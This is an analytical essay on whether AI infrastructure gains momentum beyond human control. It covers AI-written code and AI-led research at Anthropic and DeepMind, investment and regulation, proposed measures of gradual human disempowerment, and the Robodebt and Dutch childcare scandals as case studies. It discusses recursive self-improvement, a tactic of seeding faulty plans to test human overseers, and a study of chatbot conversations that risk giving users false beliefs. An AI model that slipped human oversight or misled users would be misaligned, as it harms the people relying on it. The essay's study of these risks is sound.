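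Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed 25,000 workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI and matched the answers to official records of both. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they could rule out an average effect of more than 1% on either. An October 2025 study by the Budget Lab at Yale found no sign of unusual disruption in the American job market as a whole.

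AI improved a great deal in 2026, so these studies are more useful as a baseline than as a forecast. They suggest that by late 2025, young workers in some occupations had become easier to replace, while the economy as a whole still depended on people almost as much as before. The American government also still depended on people for most of its revenue. About 84% came from personal income and payroll taxes in the 2024 financial year, so it was very far from being a rentier state.

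Labour's share of income is also an imperfect measure of how much institutions depend on workers, because it shows what workers are paid, not whether institutions could manage without them. If software became able to run a power grid, the control-room operators would immediately lose most of their leverage, even if the company kept them all at the same pay.

The strong claim, that institutions serve people only because they need them, is therefore wrong. Governments support people who will never work, and men kept the vote after armies stopped needing them. The weaker claim, that institutions serve people better when they depend on them, is probably right, given what happened in oil states after the 1970s, although scholars still dispute how much difference dependence makes. But all the people who kept their rights without being needed lived alongside others who were needed, often their children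 or fellow voters. No state has ever been able to run with almost no people, and even the richest oil monarchies have needed palace guards and oil workers.

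## Whether AI infrastructure already shapes the conditions of its own growth

AI companies still need people too. AI now does much of the work of building AI, including writing most of the code at leading companies, but people choose the sites, sign the contracts and raise the money. If AI also decided how much to build, and the building no longer depended on customers or investors, AI infrastructure would have the kind of momentum that Kulveit and colleagues fear, but in late 2026 it is some way from that.

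### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in its stock-market listing filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), each engineer also contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from earlier in the year, put the increase at eightfold, but relative to the whole period from 2021 to 2025.

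These figures exaggerate how much faster AI improves, because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose coding takes 40 of every 100 hours needed to develop a model, and AI makes it ten times faster. Coding then takes 4 hours but the other 60 remain, so the project takes 64 hours, which is only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, the project would still take 60 hours. To double the pace, AI would have to take over some of the other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting them.

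Claude has begun to shape the conditions of its own growth. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August, up from none in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a general instruction, under human supervision. By then, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at the company. These figures are Anthropic's own estimates, published in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* along with measures of how well people oversee the agents and how the company allocates its computing power.

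METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the same question with access to Anthropic's internal evidence. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the pace because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic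 has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research in its own work, according to Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and that the company credited Argon's unusually good score to more computing power and organisational investment. AI wrote over 75% of the lab's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

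In November, however, DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. By then Google had released four Gemini 4 models in under two months, and the October report covered only one of them. He may have seen a real change, but he gave no new measurements, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. The October finding is therefore still the better evidence.

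AI also helps to design and run the equipment. Google has used it to lay out parts of its own AI chips since about 2020. In 2025 the company described AlphaEvolve, a system that writes programs and tests them. AlphaEvolve had found a better way of assigning jobs to machines, which recovered about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. In 2016 DeepMind's software recommended cooling settings to the people who ran Google's data centres. By 2018 it was controlling the cooling directly at several sites, though operators could still take over.

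AI makes many of the operating decisions, but executives and boards still decide on expansion. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) describes a similar division of labour in software engineering, where people increasingly set the goals, limits and responsibilities, and agents do more of the planning, writing and testing.

### Control of markets

Winner drew his five patterns of reverse adaptation from the large organisations of the 1960s and 1970s, including their use of ownership and long contracts to control markets. This pattern is common in AI. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with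 some unrelated items. Google also owns more of its supply chain than most. 羅 (2026), in *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*, reports Kavukcuoglu's view that the company stays competitive by designing its own chips, building its own data centres and putting its models into its own products.

Anthropic's accounts show why a company might want long contracts. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million, which the company mainly blamed on expensive short-term contracts for computing. Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, equal to about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate of $17 billion. Revenue is growing quickly, so the real burden should be lighter, but Anthropic has to keep growing to afford these commitments. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026)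 names the off-balance-sheet commitments and the volatility of Anthropic's large customers as risks to the company's stability.

A long contract changes what a company does when demand falls. Suppose an AI company earns $100 billion a year and spends $20 billion on staff and $70 billion on computing. Then its sales fall by a fifth. If it rents computing by the month, it can cut that bill by a fifth, to $56 billion, and still make a profit of $4 billion. If it has agreed to pay $70 billion a year for ten years, it loses $10 billion a year and has idle machines. That gives it a strong reason to promote new uses for them or to ask the government for help. Several of Winner's patterns could therefore follow from the contract, even if the managers' motives stayed the same.

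Money that a company invests in AI can also return to it as sales. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Amazon and Google, for example, own shares in Anthropic and also sell it computing. In a simplified case, a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on renting the cloud company's machines. The cloud company reports $10 billion of sales and may order more machines because of them. This can make demand look larger than it is, since nobody outside the two companies has bought anything. But the cloud company has still spent the money, and will lose it if the developer never finds enough customers.

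None of these companies controls its customers the way Winner feared, at least where switching is easy. After Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November, spending on Google's models through OpenRouter overtook spending on OpenAI's, according to 商傳媒's *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026). OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models, so its users probably switch more quickly than most.

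### Influence over regulators

The AI Now Institute complained in 2025 that AI leaders were lobbying for a ruthless expansion of the power supply for data centres. That July, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres. In August, a political group called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million to spend on elections. It opposed candidates who wanted strict state laws on AI. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

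However, AI companies do not all want the same policies. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, despite industry support for the ban.

Several states have since brought in such laws. California's has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and allows only 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

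These laws show that AI companies have not captured the states, but the laws do little to restrain growth. New York's legislature originally approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the final law caps them at $1 million. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. All three laws concern safety and disclosure, and none limits how many data centres a company may build.

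Electricity regulators have more direct power over expansion. In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission decided that large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the electricity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The rule protects other customers from paying for power lines that nobody needs. It also gives data-centre owners a reason to use the electricity they have reserved, which can add to the system's momentum.

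### New work for old equipment

Winner also described organisations that finish a job and then look for another that suits their staff and equipment. Some companies that rent out computing for AI began this way. CoreWeave started by mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which required many graphics chips. In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a method that needs no miners, and the owners of those chips had to find another use for them. AI companies wanted the same kind of chip. This resembles BASF's search for new uses for its nitrogen works, except that German drivers had little reason to want BASF's expensive petrol, while AI developers were eager to rent the chips.

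The large AI companies have not yet faced this problem on the same scale. If short-term computing was expensive enough to push Anthropic into a loss, there can't have been much good equipment idle. But demand still varies during the day, and Anthropic and OpenAI charge half price for jobs that can wait up to 24 hours, much as Insull sold cheap electricity at night.

AI companies can also give spare capacity to their own researchers, an option Insull lacked. An electric utility with disappointing sales would have had idle turbines. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which $5 billion went on research and development and $2 billion on serving users. That research may well be worth the money, but it makes overbuilding harder to see, because a company with disappointing sales can fill its machines with experiments and report that they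 are fully in use.

### Promotion and bundling

When a company adds AI to a product that people already buy, its sales figures no longer show whether they wanted the AI. The AI Now Institute criticised cloud companies for automatically adding AI features to business software and raising the price, as Google did with its Workspace programs in January 2025. That October, Australia's competition regulator sued Microsoft over a similar change to its Office subscriptions. The regulator alleged that Microsoft had misled roughly 2.7 million customers by not telling them they could keep a cheaper plan without the AI assistant. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds.

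Usage figures can be just as hard to interpret. 羅 reports that Neon set records for daily use in the Gemini app and in Google's coding tool, but Google did not publish the number of users. Spending is better evidence when customers choose a model and pay for each use. Developers pay $3 per million tokens (fragments of text) they send to Neon and $15 per million it produces, and they can stop at any time.

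Anthropic's revenue is the best evidence that people want what the data centres provide. It rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. Anthropic has no popular office software or phone to bundle its models with, so most of that growth must have come from customers who decided to pay for AI. The people who use it at work may have had less choice. The AI Now Institute points out that some employers press their software engineers to use AI tools.

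Willing customers can still become dependent. In the software development that Schieferdecker describes, engineers write specifications mainly for AI agents rather than for one another. The agents turn the specifications into plans and code, then test the results. They also use records of past work, which engineers once kept to find faults, to make their next decisions. She warns that this creates new path dependencies, because whoever controls the models, computing and knowledge behind software production gains strategic power.

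Suppose a bank works this way for five years and lets most of its junior programmers go. It might move from Claude to Gemini within weeks, since both can read its specifications. Going back to human programmers could take a decade, because the bank would have to hire people and train them to understand systems that no person had written. Competition between suppliers would keep down the price the bank pays for AI, but would do little to help it manage without AI. This is the strongest case for reverse adaptation in AI so far, and it does not depend on advertising or a monopoly.

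### Crisis as a reason to build

In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the United States faced an "electron gap" with China, a term similar to the weapons "gaps" Winner described. It pointed out that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51, and urged the United States to build 100 gigawatts a year.

The figures are about right, but they make the gap look wider than it is. More than 80% of China's new capacity was wind and solar, which produce far less over a year than they would at maximum output. China also needs much of its electricity for heavy industry. The AI Now Institute's complaint that companies exploit the contest with China may be fair even though the contest is real. The American government has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and had its own military reasons for doing so.

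Claims about power shortages also mix fact and argument. Data centres used 1.9% of American electricity in 2018 and 4.4% in 2023, according to the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey forecast that data centres worldwide would need between 171 and 219 gigawatts in 2030, compared with about 60 in 2023. AI would account for around 70% of the 2030 total.

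Such forecasts can cost households money even if they turn out to be wrong. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states, holds auctions to secure enough generating capacity for later years. It uses forecasts of demand to decide how much to buy. The price rose from $29 per megawatt per day in the previous auction to $270 in July 2024, partly because new data centres were expected. Customers across the region must pay for that capacity whether or not all those data centres open.

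Many of the expected data centres may never open. Developers often ask several utilities to supply the same project and build it wherever they get the best offer. After Ohio made applicants promise to pay for what they reserved, AEP Ohio's list of proposed data centres shrank from about 30 gigawatts to 13. The developers may not have been trying to frighten anyone, since a request cost them little and they had no reason to be careful.

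Forecasters have also underestimated demand. In 2022, American grid planners expected it to grow by 2.6% over five years, and a year later they expected 4.7%. This mixed record counts against Winner's account, though the Ohio figures show that forecasts are easily inflated when nobody has to pay for being wrong.

Efficiency has not stopped the growth either. Between 2010 and 2018, data centres around the world did more than six times as much computing with only about 6% more electricity. That period is over, partly because people use more computing as it gets cheaper. Schön and colleagues report that Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite more efficient equipment and more renewable power. Microsoft reported a 29% rise since 2020, largely because of AI infrastructure. Both companies had promised to cut their net emissions to zero or below by 2030. A simpler explanation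 than Winner's "reverse adaptation" is that their executives wanted both to grow and to cut emissions, but cared more about growth.

### Who can say no

Local opponents in the United States blocked $18 billion worth of data centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025 and delayed another $46 billion, according to Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks such opposition. These sums are large for local campaigns but small beside commitments of $3 trillion. A refusal may also just move a project. In August 2025 Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large data centre, and the developer continued with it outside the city limits.

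Investors have more power over total spending. For years the largest companies could build data centres with profits from advertising and software, so they didn't have to persuade anyone to lend them money. People who clicked on adverts helped to pay for AI whether or not they wanted it, much as American drivers paid for new highways. Now the companies need to borrow. The Next Web reports that the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning more money is going out than coming in. Reuters reports that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

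This borrowing makes it harder for the companies to cut back, because they now owe interest that only future sales can cover. But it also means they need lenders' approval for the next round of building, which they did not need when they could pay for it themselves. Share prices had fallen by late November, although the Bank of England thought some still looked "stretched". A loss of investor confidence could slow expansion much faster than local planning decisions would.

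Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet, so ordinary shareholders can sell their shares but can't outvote the founders. These three people could therefore order two of the largest building programmes to slow down. This supports the view that identifiable people drive the momentum, at least at those two companies.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a slower pace of development, as Huamani notes. Anthropic is still building, and its September post linked any change in its own figures to coordination on pacing. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that all the leading labs were "quite focused" on AI that speeds up its own development. This behaviour would follow from Dafoe's argument about competition, but a company that preferred not to slow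 down might say the same things. Only a workable agreement between the companies would show which of them were sincere about slowing down.

### What would remain if demand fell

Much AI infrastructure wears out or becomes obsolete quickly, which is an important limit on its momentum. The big cloud companies generally expect their servers to last five or six years. If they stopped buying chips today, most of what they own would be out of date in the early 2030s. A power station built by Insull, by comparison, could run for decades. Other parts of the AI system would last much longer than the servers, and people outside the AI companies would pay for some of them.

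| Part of the system | How long it lasts | Who pays if demand falls |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Five or six years | The companies that own them |
| Data-centre leases | Up to 30 years | The tenant, or the landlord if the tenant fails |
| Power stations and lines | Several decades | Other electricity customers, unless the rules protect them |
| Customers' reorganised work | Years to reverse | The customers and their staff |

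The leases, the power supply and the reorganised work come closest to lock-in, because they would make it expensive to turn back even if most people decided that AI was not worth it. Rising revenue, cheap overnight computing and a company's decision to design its own chips are ordinary commerce and do not have this effect. The $3 trillion of commitments is only partly locked in. A company can often delay a building or sublet a lease, and investment analysts reported in early 2025 that Microsoft had dropped some of its planned data-centre leases.

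### Growth ahead of customers

AI infrastructure can grow faster than customer demand for a while because its growth depends on what investors expect. In Herrera's account, finance pays for infrastructure, which makes AI more capable, and greater capability makes higher productivity possible but not certain. Investors then provide more money because they expect productivity to rise. Their expectations can keep the cycle going even if the gains take years to appear.

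Self-improving AI could lengthen that period. *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*, an unsigned repost of a news story, quotes Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, calling recursive self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis". It also describes the danger of an "air pocket", in which companies spend the money and the returns do not follow. If investors accept Sekhon's reasoning, they are paying for data centres partly so that AI can build better AI, with customers coming later.

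The work of Anthropic's 30,000 agents comes closest to growth without customers, because the agents use computing to make models that will use more computing. But unlike the companies in Alexander's imaginary economy of steel and mining robots, the agents can't pay for anything. People rent the computers for them with money from customers, shareholders and lenders who expect something in return.

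No part of the system yet grows without people willing to pay for it, and those people can change their minds. In the late 1990s, American telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre for internet traffic they were sure would come. The traffic came too slowly, investors stopped lending, and by 2002 WorldCom and Global Crossing were bankrupt and most of the fibre was unused.

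## Institutional signs that a system is drifting from human interests

By the time WorldCom went bankrupt, it was obvious that telecommunications companies had laid too much fibre. People who want to correct a system need signs that appear earlier, while it is still easy to change course. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure whether people are losing influence to AI, but few have produced data yet, and the largest study so far measured individual users rather than institutions.

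### Measures that researchers have proposed

Kulveit and colleagues suggest separate measures for the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, how many major corporate decisions AI mainly makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. Their cultural measures include the share of popular content that people still create and the number of people who have close relationships with AI. In politics, they would look at how complicated laws have become, how much courts, ministries and security forces use AI, and whether voting and other democratic procedures still affect what happens.

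Many of these figures measure how much people use AI, not how much influence they have lost. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short forum post, points out that programmers who let AI write all their code may not have lost anything important. Tax law was also hard to understand long before AI. Kulveit and colleagues admit that many systems have no outside reference point, so nobody knows what score a well-run country should get.

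Striking events can be just as hard to interpret. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, in which one of Kulveit's co-authors collects warning signs, reports that Albania has appointed an AI called Diella as a minister. But Diella's ministerial title doesn't show who makes the decisions. Diella began as a chatbot that helped citizens use online services, and an obscure program that selects tax returns for audit might have more influence.

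In an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, another co-author, described plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Other people were doing most of the work on it. They wanted to turn the argument into concrete questions, so that experts and skilled forecasters could put probabilities on them instead of writing rival papers. The index does not seem to have appeared yet. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus listed three indexes, on the spread of AI, readiness for human-level AI in 2030 and threats to American democracy.

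*U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025) describes an index that averages forecasters' probability estimates for 39 events. A disempowerment index might work similarly, but an average can hide the most important estimate. If forecasters put nine events at 5% and a tenth at 95%, the index would be 14%, the same as if all ten were at 14%. That average would be very misleading if the tenth event were that nobody could shut the system down any more.

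Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, want to measure how much power different groups have to shape AI. So far they have developed the theory, the first of ten steps the OECD recommends for building an index. *AI Amplified Democratic Backsliding* has collected 29 indicators about AI and 88 about the health of democracy for an index that estimates how exposed each country is. It recommends watching for small early triggers, because the damage may be harder to reverse than in the past. This is sensible, but watching for small triggers also produces more false alarms.

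### Who could decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) take a more exact approach in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They use the idea of a decisive coalition, a group that can settle a decision if its members agree. A coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

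Suppose five managers decide by majority vote where a utility should build. Any three of them can carry the vote, so there are ten possible winning groups of three, all made up of people. If AI systems replace two of the managers, only one of the ten groups contains no AI, and it needs all three remaining people to agree. Replacing a third manager looks much like replacing the first two, but it gives the AI systems a majority, so they can decide everything without the two remaining people, who can no longer decide anything without an AI's vote.

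AI can also gain influence without a vote. If software narrows a list of forty sites to the three that managers see, it has made most of the decision before they meet. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control. Their model also has an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything, and they suggest monitoring how close an institution is to that state.

It is harder to tell whether the power people have on paper is real and will last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes people's current influence from their chance of losing it for good. A town under an emergency administrator may have little say this year but hold elections next spring, while satisfied customers of an excellent AI-run utility may have no way to take back control if the service gets worse.

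*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending human overseers some cases they ought to reject. For example, a tester could hide 50 faulty plans among 1,000 sound ones. If the overseers catch 45, their approval is evidence that a plan is sound, but if they catch only three, the software is making the decisions. A reply to the post warns that such a test mostly finds the failures its designers expected. An official might spot a fault but keep quiet for fear of liability, or report it and wait months for anyone to act.

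### What Anthropic measured

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of disempowerment in practice. The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe", so no researcher had to read users' messages.

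The study examined three dangers: that a conversation could give someone false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. Among severe risks, false beliefs were the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

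These figures mostly describe the potential for harm. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user sending a message Claude had written and later regretting it. They found signs that people had acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions they regretted in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, since few people return to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong. The ratings are also approximate. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and rating a moderate case as severe counts as agreement by this measure.

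Moderate and severe cases became more common in feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The reason may be changes in the models, in who sends feedback, or in how much those people trust AI.

The study by Sharma and colleagues can't show whether an institution is drifting, because they examined whether each person sees the world accurately and acts on their own values. Someone could do both and still be unable to influence a utility's decisions. The researchers say that a person can be empowered in their sense while the world around them fails to match their values. They suggest, however, that if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the people in those teams have partly stopped using their own judgement, a growing share of important work could reflect values that nobody holds.

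Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, a finding that also matters for measuring institutions. A company that relied on customer satisfaction to detect this problem would conclude that things were going well.

### Eight signs

The table lists signs that someone could look for in a particular institution, such as an electricity company or a benefits agency.

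| Sign | What to measure | What would count as worsening | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system consumes more of its own output | Share of its electricity, computing or revenue that goes into running and expanding itself | The share rises for years while services to people stay the same | The system is young and still building capacity |
| Its income no longer depends on the people it serves | Share of income from subsidies, guarantees, related companies or users who can't leave | Income holds up when users complain or leave | It serves people who can't pay, as a fire brigade does |
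| Regulators rely on the operator's data | Share of regulators' decisions based on figures that an outsider has checked | Outside checks become rarer, or regulators can no longer repeat the operator's calculations | Regulators audit random samples and find few errors |
| Managers restate its purpose after the fact | Differences between the original case for the system and later ones | Targets disappear once the system has missed them | Needs changed, and an elected body approved the new purpose |
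| Appeals rarely get a hearing or succeed | Number of appeals, success rate, waiting time, and whether the rule changes afterwards | Fewer people get a hearing, or one person's success changes nothing for others | Decisions improved, so fewer people have grounds for appeal |
| People can no longer run the service without it | Number of staff who can do the work, and how long they take to restore the service | Recovery takes longer every year | The old method was worse, and a second supplier could take over |
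| Nobody has both the authority and the means to halt it | Who may order a stop, and whether they have the staff, money and information to carry it out | The authority and the means end up with different bodies | The law protects an essential service from sudden political interference |
| It keeps growing after demand falls | New capacity ordered, compared with what people pay to use | Orders continue for longer than existing contracts can explain | Projects were half finished, or demand will probably recover |

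Only some of these signs come from people who set out to measure a loss of influence. The first adapts the proposal by Kulveit and colleagues to track AI's share of the economy, and the second is based on their comparison of AI-powered governments to oil states. Moon and Boudreaux suggest checking whether an organisation could restore human decision-making, and their coalitions cover the authority to stop a system but not the means to do so. Winner described organisations that find new missions and publish information selectively, but he didn't turn these patterns into measurements.

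The other signs are inferences from historical cases. American utilities kept ordering power stations after demand slowed in the 1970s. Massachusetts could cancel highways because its governor had the authority, and federal rules later let states keep the money. The sign about appeals comes from the two benefits scandals below, so those scandals can't independently test it. Nobody has tested the eight signs together.

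The results can depend heavily on how an analyst defines self-consumption. If an AI company uses half its computing for research, the analyst could count all of that as self-consumption, or none of it because the research may lead to products that people want. The trend is meaningful only if the analyst uses the same definition throughout.

### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme used software to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The software made decisions about people on a large scale, though it did simple arithmetic and was not AI. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, and it relied heavily on income averaging. The software spread a person's yearly income from tax records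 evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving benefits.

Suppose a student earns $13,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights, but the software averages her earnings over the whole year, which gives $500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the software calculates that the government overpaid her by $200 a fortnight, or $2,600 in all. She owes nothing, but to prove it she may have to find payslips that are several years old.

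Such cases were easy to foresee because many people on benefits don't earn steady incomes, as the policy researcher Peter Whiteford explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Students are especially likely to get wrong results because the academic year and the tax year don't match.

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It did not collect all of this money, but The New Daily (2023) reports that it wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. Some of the harm was worse than financial loss. Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the royal commission, a public inquiry that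 reported in 2023.

By the end of 2016, about eighteen months in, the scheme was attracting heavy public criticism. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, began ruling that income averaging could not prove a debt. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the department did not appeal against his decisions and, according to the commission, "felt free to reject the reasoning" and carried on. An appeal would have taken the cases to the tribunal's second tier, where the rulings would have become public.

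People who appealed were winning, but their victories changed nothing for anyone else. That was a better sign of drift than the number of successful appeals, which would have been reassuring. The commission later recommended that senior officials be told about important tribunal decisions, and that the tribunal's replacement publish its first-tier decisions.

Regulators' dependence on the department was also at least partly visible. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, examined the scheme in 2017 and did not stop it. The commission found that officials had misled his office. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on a law blog, notes that the commission also strongly criticised the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends a legal duty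 on departments to help the Ombudsman, a stronger power for him to obtain information, and a log of his office's communications with any department it investigates.

The scheme's funding did not depend on the people it affected, who could not switch to another benefits agency. But this is true of every benefits agency, including good ones, so it would have been little use as a warning. Several other signs were absent. The stated purpose stayed the same, the software used very few resources, and ministers could have stopped the scheme at any time.

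A court case finally stopped Robodebt. Victoria Legal Aid first brought a challenge for Madeleine Masterton, but the department cancelled her debt and the court never ruled on the method. Its lawyers then brought a case for Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful and stopped raising debts from income averaging alone. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that several official inquiries and numerous tribunal decisions had failed to stop the scheme. In 2020 the government agreed to a settlement worth $1.2 billion, including refunds and cancelled debts.

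The commission recommended that the agency consult its public-facing staff when designing new programmes and give them better ways to report problems. These staff are the first to hear about a wrong debt, so an agency that replaced them with software would need another way to find out.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits. The problems began soon after the benefit started in 2005 and became worse in the 2010s, when politicians wanted tougher action against fraud. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the authority often demanded back the entire year's benefit. A family that received €10,000 and could account for all but €300 of its own contribution might have to repay the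 full €10,000.

From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning program to decide whose claims its staff should check. The program gave each claim a risk score based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that staff who checked a high-risk claim received no explanation of the score. The program therefore helped choose the victims, but the harshest part of the scandal came from officials and judges, who read the law to mean that a small error could cost a family its entire benefit.

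The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many fell deeply into debt, and some lost their homes or saw their relationships break down.

In this case, the low success rate of appeals would have correctly signalled a problem. For most of the 2010s the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the authority's all-or-nothing interpretation of the law, so parents usually lost. But an observer could easily have concluded that they lost because the law was clear and they had broken it. The court changed its interpretation in October 2019 and later apologised.

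The clearest early public warning came in August 2017, when the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families whose payments the authority had stopped three years earlier. He found that the authority had treated them unfairly and recommended compensation. A lawyer inside the authority had reached a similar conclusion that March, but her memo became public only in 2020. Members of parliament struggled to get full answers, and some parents who asked for their files received pages that were almost completely blacked out. This fits the third sign, because the people supposed to supervise the authority depended on it for the facts.

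Income may also have mattered. In 2013 ministers expected the extra anti-fraud work to pay for itself through the money it recovered. A team in that position has a financial reason to find fraud, whether or not its targets have done anything wrong.

The scandal ended gradually. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, together with two persistent members of parliament, uncovered much of what had happened. The junior minister responsible resigned in December 2019. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that officials, ministers, parliament and judges had all failed the parents, and the government resigned the following month. Repairing the damage has taken much longer than stopping it, and parents waited years for compensation, partly because the authority had to work out what it had done in each case.

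### What the two scandals say about the signs

In Australia, almost three years passed between heavy public criticism and a change in the method. In the Netherlands, about two years passed between the Ombudsman's report and the court's new interpretation. The signs about appeals and who controlled the facts were the most useful. Those about growth and self-consumption were of little use because they suit power grids and data centres better than benefits agencies. A total across all eight signs would therefore not mean the same thing everywhere.

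The cases also show that a serious failure can accompany either a high or a low success rate on appeal. Australians won their appeals but the department ignored the decisions, while Dutch parents lost theirs. It is more useful to follow a sample of successful appeals to see whether the agency then corrected similar cases without waiting for each person to complain.

Neither government depended much on the people it harmed. Benefit claimants had little money to withhold, and most could not have hurt the state by striking. Courts, journalists and elected politicians still stopped both schemes, which counts against the strongest claim about dependence. But the help came late, and in countries where governments still needed most of their citizens.

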